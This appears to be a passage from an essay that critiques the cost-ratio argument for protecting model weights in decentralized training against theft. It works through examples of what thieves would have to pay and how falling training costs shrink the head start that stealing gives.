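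Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 enough because they see the danger as a thief who can afford the cheaper attack but not the full training. At a ratio of 0.1, that describes groups with 10% to 100% of the full training budget, but at 0.6 it describes only those with 60% to 100%.

This argument is reasonable for the largest models, but it depends on their size. The Pluralis-8B run used at most 330 nodes for 40 days, or 13,200 node-days. A tenth of that is 1,320 node-days, which 44 similar machines could provide in a month. At $10 a day each, the thief would pay about $13,000. So 0.1 would offer little protection for a model of that size, even if someone had proved that no attack could do better.

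Groups that can afford the full training are also a danger, because at a ratio of 0.1 they would save up to 90% of the training cost. Long's 2024 paper points out that a central service is also cheaper to run than a network spread over the internet.

The idea that a tenth is out of reach for most groups also fits poorly with the purpose of the project. Long's 2024 paper argues that strangers with a financial incentive can pool more computing power than any company. He estimates that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 graphics chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. If this is right, a group of thieves could pool their machines as well. They would need an incentive and a way to share the stolen model, but only a fraction of the compute that the honest participants had already assembled.

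### When training gets cheaper

The ratio of two costs doesn't determine how large either one is. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year. This rate is made up, and the real one may be faster or slower. The table shows what it would cost in later years to train a model equivalent to one that originally cost $100 million.

| Years later | Training from scratch | Attack at a ratio of 0.6 | Attack at a ratio of 0.1 |
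|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| 4 | $6.3 million | $3.8 million | $630,000 |
| 6 | $1.6 million | $940,000 | $160,000 |

The ratios stay the same in every row, but the number of people who can afford the attack grows. Faster computers would hardly affect an encrypted file. A 64-fold speedup, the same gain as in the last row, takes only six bits off the strength of a 128-bit key, and the owner can use a longer key for the next file.

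Supporters could reply that the model loses value at the same time. After six years, anyone with $1.6 million could train an equally good model, so few people would pay much for access and a thief would gain little. That is right, and it suggests that the ratio is better read as the head start a thief gains by stealing the model instead of training one. At a ratio of 0.1, a group with $10 million could steal the model today but would have to wait about 3.3 years to afford training one. At 0.6, a group with $60 million would gain only about nine months. If costs halved every two years instead, both head starts would be twice as long.

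The participants need to earn back their money before honest competitors can match the model. At 0.6, theft shortens this period by a few months for a well-funded thief. At 0.1, a thief might sell the model years before an honest competitor with the same budget could.

The example assumes that training and theft get cheaper at the same rate. This is likely if the savings come from cheaper chips, since both use the same hardware. If they come from better network designs or training methods, a thief who has to repair an old model may benefit less than someone who trains a new one, and stealing could stop being worthwhile. A better repair method would make stealing more worthwhile. One could appear at any time, and the participants couldn't respond by changing the transforms on shards that a thief had already copied.
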